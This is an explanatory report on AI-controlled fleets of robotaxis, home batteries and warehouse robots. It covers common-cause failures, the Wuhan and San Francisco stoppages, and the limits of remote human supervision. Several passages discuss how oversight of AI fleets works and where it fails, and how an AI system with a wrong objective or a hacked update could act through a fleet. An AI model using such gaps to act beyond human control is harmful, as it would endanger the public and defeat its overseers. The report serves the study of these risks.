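# AI control of networks of unattended devices: risks, safeguards and the case for specific oversight

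## What these networks are and how AI runs them

Many machines that once needed an operator beside them now work in large groups controlled by remote software. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, home batteries feed the electricity grid without their owners' attention, and wheeled robots move shelves through warehouses. Car chargers, delivery drones and household robots are starting to work this way too. A company's central computers receive reports from the machines and send back instructions, limits or new software, and one message can reach thousands of them.

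This arrangement lets Californian households together do the work of a power station, and it lets a robotaxi company correct a driving fault in every car without calling any into a garage. It also concentrates control, so a bad instruction can reach the devices in the same way as a good one, whether it comes from a programming error, an intruder or an AI system with the wrong objective. Most known trouble has come from ordinary software faults and security flaws. The idea that an AI system could use a whole fleet to cause harm rests mainly on simulation and argument. Telling these risks apart requires knowing the parts of a network and where AI is used in them.

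### Devices, fleets and controllers

An *unattended device* is a machine that senses or acts in the physical world with no person on site ready to take over. People may still be nearby. A robotaxi carrying a passenger is unattended because nobody expects the passenger to drive, and so is a battery in the garage of an occupied house. A *fleet* is a set of many unattended devices that take commands or updates from a common source. The *fleet controller* is the software, with or without AI, that decides what the devices do, and the *fleet operator* is the organisation that runs this software and is responsible for it.

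The clearest example in transport is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put its driverless fleet at 4,488 vehicles at the end of November 2026. The fleet has probably grown since June, when the US road safety regulator listed 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation driving systems in an earlier recall (NHTSA, 2026), though the two counts may not cover the same vehicles. People familiar with Waymo's plans told the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The November fleet was a little over half the 2026 target.

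In energy, Sunrun, a US company that installs and manages home solar panels and batteries, counted more than 120,000 home batteries in its Californian fleet in October 2026 (Sunrun, 2026). Tesla's fleet overlaps with Sunrun's. *Tesla Powerwalls supply most of record 745 MW California grid dispatch* (Lambert, 2026) reports that more than 85,000 owners of Tesla's Powerwall battery took part in a record discharge on 6 October. Sunrun is also the biggest sales channel for Powerwalls, and both companies claim credit for many of the same batteries, so adding the two figures would count those batteries twice.

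Amazon runs more robots than any other organisation. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that it had more than one million in October 2026, in warehouses around the world. Robots in different warehouses share no aisles, so a single traffic command may be able to reach far fewer machines than the company total.

Networked devices are hardest to count in homes. In September 2026 Sunrun (2026), Tesla and Renew Home, a firm that manages smart thermostats, announced that they would enrol nearly 21,000 "flexible energy devices" in a new scheme with the Californian utility PG&E, paid for by Google. This figure is a planned total for household energy equipment, not only batteries, as the companies' wider programme also includes thermostats, solar panels and electric cars. There is no comparable figure for household robots. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer,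 Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, includes household robots among the millions of robots in use today, but its totals are for world markets and don't show the size of any one fleet.

### One command through the loop

On the evening of 6 October 2026, during a heat wave, Sunrun and Tesla discharged home batteries into California's grid, delivering 745 megawatts at the peak. Sunrun says this matches the demand of every household in San Francisco and San Jose. Coordinating any fleet of devices involves much the same steps.

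Each battery first reports its state: how much energy it holds, how much power it is giving or taking, whether its grid connection is normal. Some reports arrive late and some never arrive, so the controller has to estimate the state of the fleet. A simplified version of the sum runs like this. Suppose a battery holds *e* kilowatt-hours, the household keeps back *r* in case of a power cut, the event lasts *T* hours, and the hardware can deliver at most *m* kilowatts. The battery can then offer, for the whole event, a power of

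min( *m*, (*e* − *r*) / *T* )

kilowatts, and the fleet can offer the sum of these amounts over all the batteries that the controller expects to respond. A battery with 12 kilowatt-hours in store and 3 held back can offer 3 kilowatts over three hours, even if its hardware could manage 5. Real fleets are uneven, which is why a mere count of batteries tells the controller little. On 9 September 2026, by Sunrun and Tesla's figures, 110,000 Powerwalls gave 517 megawatts, or about 4.7 kilowatts each, while some 30,000 batteries from other makers gave 63 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts each.

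The next step is to choose an action, which may or may not involve AI. The simplest method is a fixed rule. In one of the two state programmes behind the October record, the batteries discharge when the day-ahead wholesale price of electricity passes $200 per megawatt-hour. In the other, a utility can call an event, as PG&E did for the heat wave in September. Nothing in Sunrun's account suggests that AI helped trigger the largest home-battery events on record.

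An optimiser searches possible schedules for the one that scores best on a stated objective, such as the lowest cost, within stated limits, such as each household's reserve. A learned policy maps situations to actions. Engineers train it on data instead of writing its rules, and nobody can simply read those rules off. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Asked to get the grid through a hot evening, it might look up the weather warning, check how much charge the fleet has, draft a schedule, send it, and revise it an hour later.

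In practice, operators combine these methods. In summer 2025, PG&E used the batteries of more than 1,000 Sunrun customers to relieve about two dozen overstretched power lines and substations. According to Sunrun (2026), each location received different instructions, which drew on machine learning, weather forecasts and daily forecasts of local demand. By that description, machine learning helped shape the instructions but did not choose them outright.

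The command then passes down a chain of organisations. A state agency or a utility asks for power, and Sunrun coordinates the dispatch for its own customers, more than 80,000 Californian households in July 2026 (Sunrun, 2026). In the home, the battery's electronics convert its direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses. The battery then reports its new state, which starts the loop again. An outside evaluation of the PG&E scheme, which Sunrun summarised in its own press release, found that the batteries sent power to the right place at the right time in nearly 99% of events. Sunrun (2026) counted more than 1,300 dispatches across its 17 programmes in 2025, with at least one programme active every day.

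If the link to the controller fails, software in the home has to take over. Depending on its design, it may finish its existing schedule or return to the household's own settings. Either choice is normally harmless for a single battery, but a hundred thousand batteries stopping in the same second could disturb the grid. A robotaxi at speed has no similarly harmless default, so its on-board software must bring it to a *minimal risk condition*, a state such as a controlled stop that a device enters when it cannot continue safely. Devices of the same model usually have the same fallback software, so if they all lose their link, they can all react in the same way at once.

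### Where the AI sits

AI can run on the device, in the central controller, or in an agent that uses the controller as a tool. A single fleet may use AI in several of these places.

AI often runs on the device itself. Waymo's cars use onboard software to interpret the road and steer. In Amazon's warehouses, a robotic arm named Sparrow uses AI models to recognise hundreds of millions of different products, and a wheeled robot named Proteus, in service since 2022, finds its own way around people and obstacles. A mistake by such software happens in one machine at a time, but every machine with the same version can repeat it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes one such fault, in which a Waymo vehicle on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane it could not cross. The fault lay in an AI driving system, but the description does not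 specify whether it came from a learned component or ordinary code.

Some large networks also use AI in the central controller, usually for a narrow task. Amazon's DeepFleet is a set of AI models that direct robot traffic inside its warehouses. Infobae reports Amazon's claim that DeepFleet cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. A poor decision by the central controller can affect many robots at once, even if each robot's own software works correctly.

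In the new arrangement, an AI agent uses the controller as a tool. As of late 2026, it is hard to find a documented case of such an agent running a whole fleet day to day. The closest example is probably the next version of Proteus. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* describes a robot that takes tasks in conversational language and works out the priority, route and timing itself. Amazon was still testing it in its laboratories and expected to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Even then, a worker would be giving tasks to a robot, rather than an agent giving orders to thousands of robots. Vermeer and colleagues discuss AI agents that direct large numbers of robots, but they argue that this is a future danger and report no case of it.

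Some of the literature uses the word "agent" much more loosely. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, applies it to any active software component with a function, from controlling a heating system to driving a car. Every fleet has contained many agents for years by that definition, so the looser usage can make such systems seem more common than they are.

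### Remote operation, automation and autonomy

Remote operation, automation and autonomy are different, though reports on these fleets often treat them as one thing. In remote operation, a person elsewhere makes the decisions and the device carries them out. In automation, a machine follows steps that people fixed in advance. In autonomy, a machine works out for itself how to reach a goal in circumstances nobody specified beforehand. Usage varies, and the difference between automation and autonomy is one of degree. Darius and colleagues make a related distinction between deterministic software, such as a heating controller, and probabilistic software, whose next action nobody can predict because too many internal parameters and outside influences affect it.

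They also hold that autonomous software must be able to recognise when it should hand control to a human. In a robotaxi fleet this leads to *remote assistance*, in which a distant person helps a device with a situation it cannot resolve. The car keeps driving itself, unlike in remote operation, and the person helps only with the difficulty.

A battery that discharges when a price passes $200 is automated and takes remote commands, but it has almost no autonomy. A Waymo car has a great deal of autonomy in traffic but also takes remote commands, because the company decides from afar where and in what weather it may drive. After the flooding fault came to light, Waymo tightened the weather limits and changed the maps through an *over-the-air update*, which is new software or data sent to devices over a network. Every affected vehicle had the change by 20 April 2026 (NHTSA, 2026), but Waymo's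 formal recall report is dated 6 May. A central decision can therefore change how a whole fleet operates before the formal paperwork exists, even though each car drives independently.

### Four properties that may set these fleets apart

Those who see a new kind of risk in these networks tend to cite four properties: the devices are numerous, share software, take commands remotely and have nobody on site. Vermeer and colleagues make the starkest argument, that robots will vastly outnumber the officials responsible for overseeing them, that many robots may share a single vulnerability, and that an attacker could be "one software update or hack away" from acting through them at a distance. They also write that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing good practice, properly applied, could mitigate those risks. They are alarmed by highly capable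 AI combined with mobile, dexterous robots, a much narrower class than the fleets now in service.

*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the engineering body IEEE, describes electricity networks in which millions of devices at the edge of the grid exchange measurements and control data. According to the report, these networks differ from the older grid, which had a clear hierarchy, in that their equipment, communications and markets are tightly coupled.

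The fleets described above fit this claim to different degrees. Waymo has thousands of cars, and Amazon's million robots are spread over many buildings. Waymo's cars clearly share software, since the company owns every vehicle covered by the flooding recall and knows which software each one runs. Shared software is also the property that comes to mind after events such as the robotaxi outage in Wuhan, China. The batteries in Sunrun's fleet respond to the same command, but they come from several manufacturers and may not have the same flaws.

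Remote command can limit harm as well as spread it. In November 2026 Waymo announced two recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that mishandled hand signals from police. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company finished the update for hand signals on 6 November, thirteen days before it filed the recall. It had no remedy yet for the freeway fault, so it took its cars off freeways across the United States. California had already barred them from its freeways.

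"Nobody on site" is the loosest of the four. Amazon's staff work in the same buildings as its robots, and a family can usually switch off its own battery. To step in during a failure, people like these would need to notice it, know what to do and have a switch within reach. How likely that is will differ between a warehouse aisle, a garage and a freeway.

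## How one fault stops a whole fleet

If a thousand machines break down for unrelated reasons, they mostly do so on different days, and a small repair crew can keep up. In a *common-cause failure*, many devices fail from one shared cause. The best-known case among robotaxis is probably the evening of 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, when at least 100 driverless cars stopped on the roads. Nobody has published the cause. The general ways devices fail together are much better understood, and most of them can happen without AI.

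### What the devices share

Over-the-air updates are the most obvious shared cause, since a mistake in one goes to every device that receives it. Sending the update to a few devices first can limit the damage. The mistake may be in data that the devices rely on. In August 2024 Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, suspended operations because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). It is unclear whether an update introduced that fault, but cars using the same map are likely to go wrong at the same spot.

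A fault in a shared model can stay hidden for much longer. All the cars running one version of a driving model have the same learned behaviour, including behaviour its engineers have never seen, and a fault in that behaviour causes no trouble until a car meets the situation that triggers it. Waymo's flooding fault worked this way, whether or not it was in a learned component, since it would have affected many cars at once only in a storm that flooded many roads.

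Devices may also depend on a shared cloud service for tasks, maps or human help. If the service or the link to it fails, working devices can become useless. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* recounts how Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes on 18 May 2022. Its employees could not control the cars remotely or speak to the passengers. Little was at stake then, judging by the permit for paid rides that Cruise obtained two weeks later, which covered only 30 cars.

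An outside event can stop a fleet even when nothing inside it is broken, by setting off the same safety response in every device it reaches. In December 2025, for example, a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped across the city. Waymo cars got stuck there again on 4 July 2026, after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应* (箫, 2026) reports the company's explanation that heavy congestion and an unplanned road closure trapped some of the cars, and that several ran out of charge while they waited and needed towing. AI was driving the cars, but Waymo attributes the problem to the traffic jam.

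One of these causes can also lead to another. When a cloud service fails, every car may make the same precautionary stop, and the stopped cars then block the road.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design backup systems faced this problem long before robotaxis existed. A nuclear power station may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but a flood could ruin both. Reliability engineers developed the beta-factor model for such cases in the 1970s. It separates the failures that affect one device alone from those that affect all the devices together.

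Let *p* be the probability that a given device fails on a given day from any cause, and let *β* (beta) be the share of those failures that have a common cause. A device then fails on its own with probability (1 − *β*)*p*, and it fails along with every other device with probability *βp*. In a fleet of *N* devices, the chance that all of them fail on the same day is approximately

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]<sup>*N*</sup>

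The second term, the chance that every device fails independently on the same day, is negligible even for a handful of devices. That leaves *βp*, which does not contain *N*, so a fleet-wide failure is as likely in a fleet of ten thousand as in a fleet of ten.

In an invented example, an operator has 1,000 devices, each with a probability of failure of *p* = 0.001 a day, and *β* = 0.1. On average one device fails a day, since 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and this average would be the same if *β* were zero. But if *β* were zero, the chance of all 1,000 failing together would be 0.001 to the power of 1,000, which is practically zero. With *β* at 0.1, the chance is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a day, or about once in 10,000 days (27 years). Among thirty such operators, a fleet-wide failure would happen roughly once a year.

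This assumes that the thirty operators are independent. If several of them rent computers from the same cloud company, one fault could stop several fleets at once. For the same *β*, the public would then see fewer but larger events.

The same figures show why a good record with single devices is weak evidence about the fleet. In a year the operator gathers 365,000 device-days of experience but only 365 fleet-days, and in this model the number of fleet-days determines how many opportunities there have been for a common-cause failure. After three years the operator would still have about a 90% chance of never having seen a fleet-wide failure. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen no more than once in 27 years, it would have to run the fleet for about 82 years without one.

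Making devices more reliable doesn't necessarily make the whole fleet less likely to fail at once. Suppose the operator's engineers eliminate nine tenths of the separate failures but none of the common ones. The average falls from 1 failure a day to 0.19, but the whole fleet still fails once in 27 years. *β* rises from 0.1 to about 0.53, because the common failures now make up more than half of a much smaller total.

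The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause hits every device. A real fault may reach only devices with a certain software version, in a certain district or on a certain mobile network. Later models allow for partial failures, but they need more data, and shared-cause failures are too rare to provide much. An operator can also change *β*, for instance by running different software versions in different parts of the fleet.

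### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

Apollo Go's largest operation is in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, the city's traffic police began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars stopped in the road, according to Zhang (2026), *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Videos showed cars with their hazard lights flashing on main roads and elevated highways while other drivers steered around them. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) called it the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China.

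One passenger told Chinese media that the car had been jerky from the start, then turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a driving system fault and a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds, was told there was a network fault, and got out. According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a woman named Zhou rode for more than ten minutes with an active fault warning before her car stopped on an elevated road. She did not dare to get out until a passing traffic officer helped her.

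A passenger named Lu was stuck on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that customer service did not answer his calls and that an automated voice message blamed a "network issue" after about half an hour. HK01 gives what appears to be the same man's account, adding that lorries were passing on both sides. At about 10 p.m., after nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the hard shoulder, and police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11. These times imply that his car stopped at around 8 p.m., almost an hour before the first call to the police, so either they are imprecise or the trouble began earlier than the police statement suggests.

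Early on 1 April the police announced that all the passengers were out and nobody was hurt. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer said that 100 or more cars were affected. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step into fast traffic and called the police instead. Slashdot's *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways* reproduces a passage from WIRED that cites photos and videos of several collisions. One driver told WIRED that she had passed a minivan that had been in a rear-end collision with a stationary robotaxi, and that the back of the robotaxi was badly damaged.

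The share of the fleet that stopped is unclear because reports of the fleet's size differ widely. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400 cars in Wuhan, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives more than 1,000. A hundred stopped cars would be about a quarter of the first figure and less than a tenth of the second. Since 100 is a minimum, the evidence fits a partial failure and a stop of the whole fleet equally well.

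#### What is known of the cause

The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and did not elaborate. On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation. Baidu did not respond to reporters at first. At the end of April it confirmed only that its Wuhan service was suspended while the local government investigated, as 星岛头条's *百度「萝卜快跑」停驶事故后 据报中国暂停发放自动驾驶汽车牌照* (2026) reports. In its first-quarter results, Baidu (2026) claimed an "outstanding safety record" for Apollo Go and left Wuhan out of its list of robotaxi highlights. By 5 September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily.

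Some Chinese reports are more definite. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered a minimal-risk stop, and 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) calls the event a cloud system failure. Neither gives a source. Better evidence comes from Apollo Go itself, which blamed the network that night both in its voice message to passengers and through customer service. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and the central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together. Lu's car later drove itself to the side of the road, which fits Zhu's view.

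Other explanations are possible. The message on the first passenger's screen attributed the problem to the driving system, and the analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) allowed for either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms. A lost connection is therefore only the best guess, and it would not explain why the connection failed. AI was driving the cars, but nothing made public shows that it caused the outage.

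Whatever the first fault was, the way the cars stopped made its effects worse. According to Wang, Zhu thought they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside instead of halting in lanes with traffic. Analysts cited by TechNode suspected that the "safe stop" function made too little allowance for the effect of a large-scale failure on traffic. Other drivers can usually get round a single car that stops in its lane, but a hundred stopped on the main roads of one city can trap passengers faster than the company can send people to fetch them.

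Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April. Customer service told Wang that operations had resumed, but later reports contradict this. Within weeks China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). In July most of the Wuhan cars were still under covers in remote car parks. They returned in early August to three districts, Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone, though users in Caidian could order a car and wait a long time without any accepting.

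On 18 August Apollo Go also changed the risk notice in its app. The notice now lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks. Riders accept these risks when they order a car. The list is too broad to be evidence of what happened in March.

### The same failure without AI

The largest recent failure of this type began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent a faulty configuration file to the Windows computers that run its protection software. AI was not involved. According to CrowdStrike's later analysis, the file's format called for 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, so Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among those that lost their systems.

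CrowdStrike sent the faulty file to all its customers at once instead of in stages. Many of the computers crashed each time they started, so they could not download the correction, and somebody had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. This would be harder with a fleet of unattended devices.

### What AI adds

Identical faults are not new, since every copy of an ordinary program has the same bugs. Such faults are harder to find in advance in a learned model, because reviewers cannot read its rules the way they read conventional code, and its mistakes tend to occur in situations that were rare or absent in its training data. Nobody has a full list of those situations. A second copy of the model is no use as a check, because it would make the same mistakes.

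How many cars fail together depends on how many meet the unfamiliar situation at about the same time. An odd object on one street affects one car, whereas a snowstorm or a citywide power cut can present hundreds of cars with the same strange scene within an hour. In the beta-factor model, *β* may be low on most days and very high on a few, so an estimate from ordinary driving would miss the high values.

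Fixing one fault can introduce another. Engineers can retrain the model on the situation it got wrong, but this may change its behaviour in other situations, and the new version then goes out to the whole fleet.

Some faults also escape any test of a single car, however thorough. Suppose a road closes and 200 robotaxis all choose the same detour, which is the best route for any one of them. The detour jams, every car recalculates, and they all move to the next street together. Testing one car would reveal nothing wrong with its choice. Fixed rules could produce the same behavior, so this fault does not require AI either. But a learned policy has a further weakness, because its training data may come from roads with few copies of itself. As the fleet grows, the cars meet one another more often, and traffic becomes less like the traffic they learned from.

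So far, the case for these AI-specific faults rests more on reasoning than on recorded incidents. No investigator has publicly traced any of the robotaxi stoppages above to a learned blind spot or to cars reacting to each other.

AI on the device can also make a fleet less fragile. A car that can find a safe place to pull over on its own depends less on a central computer. China's draft safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, would require a system that loses its connection or its remote assistance to deal with the situation itself, according to 数智研究社. Cars built to that standard should cope better with the kind of failure that most observers suspect in Wuhan. But they would also rely more on the driving model they all share, so a flaw in that model would matter more.

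## How few people supervise many devices, and when that fails

A fleet's cars also share the assistants who help them. On an ordinary day, a few dozen people can serve thousands of vehicles because few vehicles need help at once. If one event leaves hundreds of cars needing help at the same time, the queue can stop them even though the cars, the network and the software all work as designed. This happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025.

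### How many devices one person can serve

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of devices one person can look after the *fan-out*. It depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a device can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person takes to help it. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other devices the person can help while the first one runs by itself, and the 1 counts the first device. A home battery can run for months without attention, so its fan-out is practically unlimited. The formula matters most for machines that move among people and keep encountering new situations.

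In an invented example, a fleet has 3,000 robotaxis and each needs one minute of help in every 300 minutes. Each taxi's neglect time is 299 minutes, so the fan-out is 299 / 1 + 1 = 300, and on average ten people are busy. Ten people on duty would not be enough, because requests arrive at random and a queue would build up in every busy spell. With fifteen on duty, about one request in ten would wait, typically for around 12 seconds, according to the standard formula for call centres.

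Suppose a city-wide event means that 1,000 of these cars each need a minute of help every three minutes. Their neglect time falls to two minutes and their fan-out to 3, so they need about 333 people, while the other 2,000 cars still need about seven.

If the operator has only fifteen assistants, they can answer fifteen requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets help about once every 67 minutes. In that time, a car drives for two minutes, gets help for one and stands still for the other 64. The table ignores the rest of the fleet and assumes that requests are evenly spaced.

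| Assistants on duty | Wait for help | Cars moving at any moment, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 64 minutes | 30 |
| 30 | 30 minutes | 60 |
| 100 | 7 minutes | 200 |
| 333 | almost none | 667 |

Doubling the staff from 15 to 30 at short notice would take great effort and still leave 940 cars stopped in the road or getting help.

### What is known of real ratios

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo does not appear to have published a newer figure. If it still had 70 assistants on duty for November's 4,488 vehicles, each would cover about 64.

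These ratios show how many people Waymo puts on a shift, not the fan-out, which is how many cars each person could serve. Some of the cars are also parked or charging at any given time. To work out the fan-out, an outsider would need to know how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. Senator Edward Markey put such questions to seven American companies in February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

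Markey's office released the replies in a single file, which opens with the letter from Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless lorries. Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, but its letter includes the two totals that give the rough worldwide figure. Waymo says its assistants answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually settles the question itself before they reply.

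A post republished by the website Human Progress treats the ratio as proof of how capable Waymo's cars are, arguing that 70 people could not cover 3,000 vehicles unless the system handled the vast majority of situations alone. By contrast, the post claims, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles before relaxing the rule, though this figure is second-hand and may not be reliable. The argument about Waymo is sound for ordinary days, but the staffing ratio is not evidence of how well the company would cope if hundreds of cars needed help at once.

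### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

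The fullest account is Waymo (2026), a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park its cars or return them to their depots.

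By Waymo's figures, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stop in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo disputes that every such stop required help, and it attributes some of them to heavy traffic or other drivers. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Several reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

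Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been more than four crossings per long stop. A fleet can therefore block streets even when its cars handle most dark signals, because the assistants have to deal with all the exceptions at once.

City dispatchers also had to queue for help. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for the emergency services, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At a regulatory conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative said there had been a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, later counted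 at least three Waymo cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The power cut set off the trouble with the AI-driven cars, and it lasted longer because people couldn't answer the cars' requests quickly enough. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks. Bad connections may have slowed the answers further, though Waymo mentioned only the backlog of requests.

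#### What regulators asked and what Waymo changed

The commission wanted to know how many vehicles had stopped, for how long and why, how this had affected the emergency services, and what would keep it from happening again. Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, but disclosed it three weeks later. The filing gives no durations beyond the two-minute threshold. Waymo also argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

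By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes to address the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they request fewer confirmations. At a city hearing on 2 March, its representatives said they had also improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people they had hired.

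Bilal Mahmood, a city legislator, compared the wait of more than 50 minutes with a state law that would soon require operators to answer such calls within 30 seconds. He also asked how the company could rely on assistants in the Philippines during a local emergency. Waymo replied that the assistants' location had made no difference in the blackout. That is plausible, because overseas staff add only about a tenth of a second of network delay each way, and cars at the junctions were waiting for minutes.

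### Supervision that can intervene

A company can truthfully say that people supervise its fleet even if those people can prevent few failures. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish *control* from *oversight*, which rules and company statements often treat as the same thing. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures, either through limits set in advance or through a person's judgement in real time. Oversight detects failures, corrects them afterwards or creates incentives to avoid them, and it includes setting policy. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control, as when somebody who hears an alarm can stop the machine in time.

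They also warn that a "human in the loop", a person whose approval an automated process requires, provides only the appearance of oversight if their job is to approve whatever the computer has already decided. To oversee the system properly, that person needs to understand it, be able to detect its failures and have enough time and authority to overrule it.

A remote assistant at Waymo meets these conditions only in part. Assistants do not watch any vehicle continuously and answer only the requests that cars send. If a car's software is wrong but registers no uncertainty, the car sends no request and no assistant checks it. Remote assistants also cannot prevent a sudden collision. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay becomes a serious problem at 70 miles an hour. At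 that speed, a car travels nearly 5 metres in the 150 milliseconds a message typically takes to reach an assistant in the US, and more than 150 metres if the full exchange takes five seconds. Waymo agrees that requests are not meant for avoiding collisions, which it leaves to the car.

An assistant's answer can still have bad effects. Markey's report cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, into a Waymo car that, after an assistant gave it incorrect information, illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo's cars can reject bad suggestions, but this one did not, so both the human check and the software check failed.

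It is harder to judge how much the confirmations in San Francisco improved safety. A car would not move without one, but Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car to wait when it would otherwise have crossed. If assistants nearly always told cars to go ahead, the confirmations added little safety and much delay, and removing most of them was sensible. But if assistants often caught mistakes, the new blackout setting removes a useful safeguard when the streets are most confusing.

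Somebody also has to watch the whole fleet. An assistant answering one car's question about a junction may not know that hundreds of other cars are waiting. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and the internet, noticed from pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent.

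The decision to suspend service was, in Manheim and Homewood's terms, control over the whole fleet, and it came nearly an hour after requests surged. Waymo's new alert is a form of oversight that could prompt such a decision sooner. The alert's value will depend on whether the person who receives it has the authority to stop a profitable service on a Saturday evening, before anyone can be sure the surge will last.

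These limits are also a problem for legal duties of human oversight. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find the European Union's oversight requirement poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

### Does better autonomy lower the peak?

The usual reply to worries about staffing is that the cars are improving. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially, that it expected this to continue, and that its staffing levels would "change accordingly". This is probably right about the average number of requests per mile, but the company has published no figures to confirm it.

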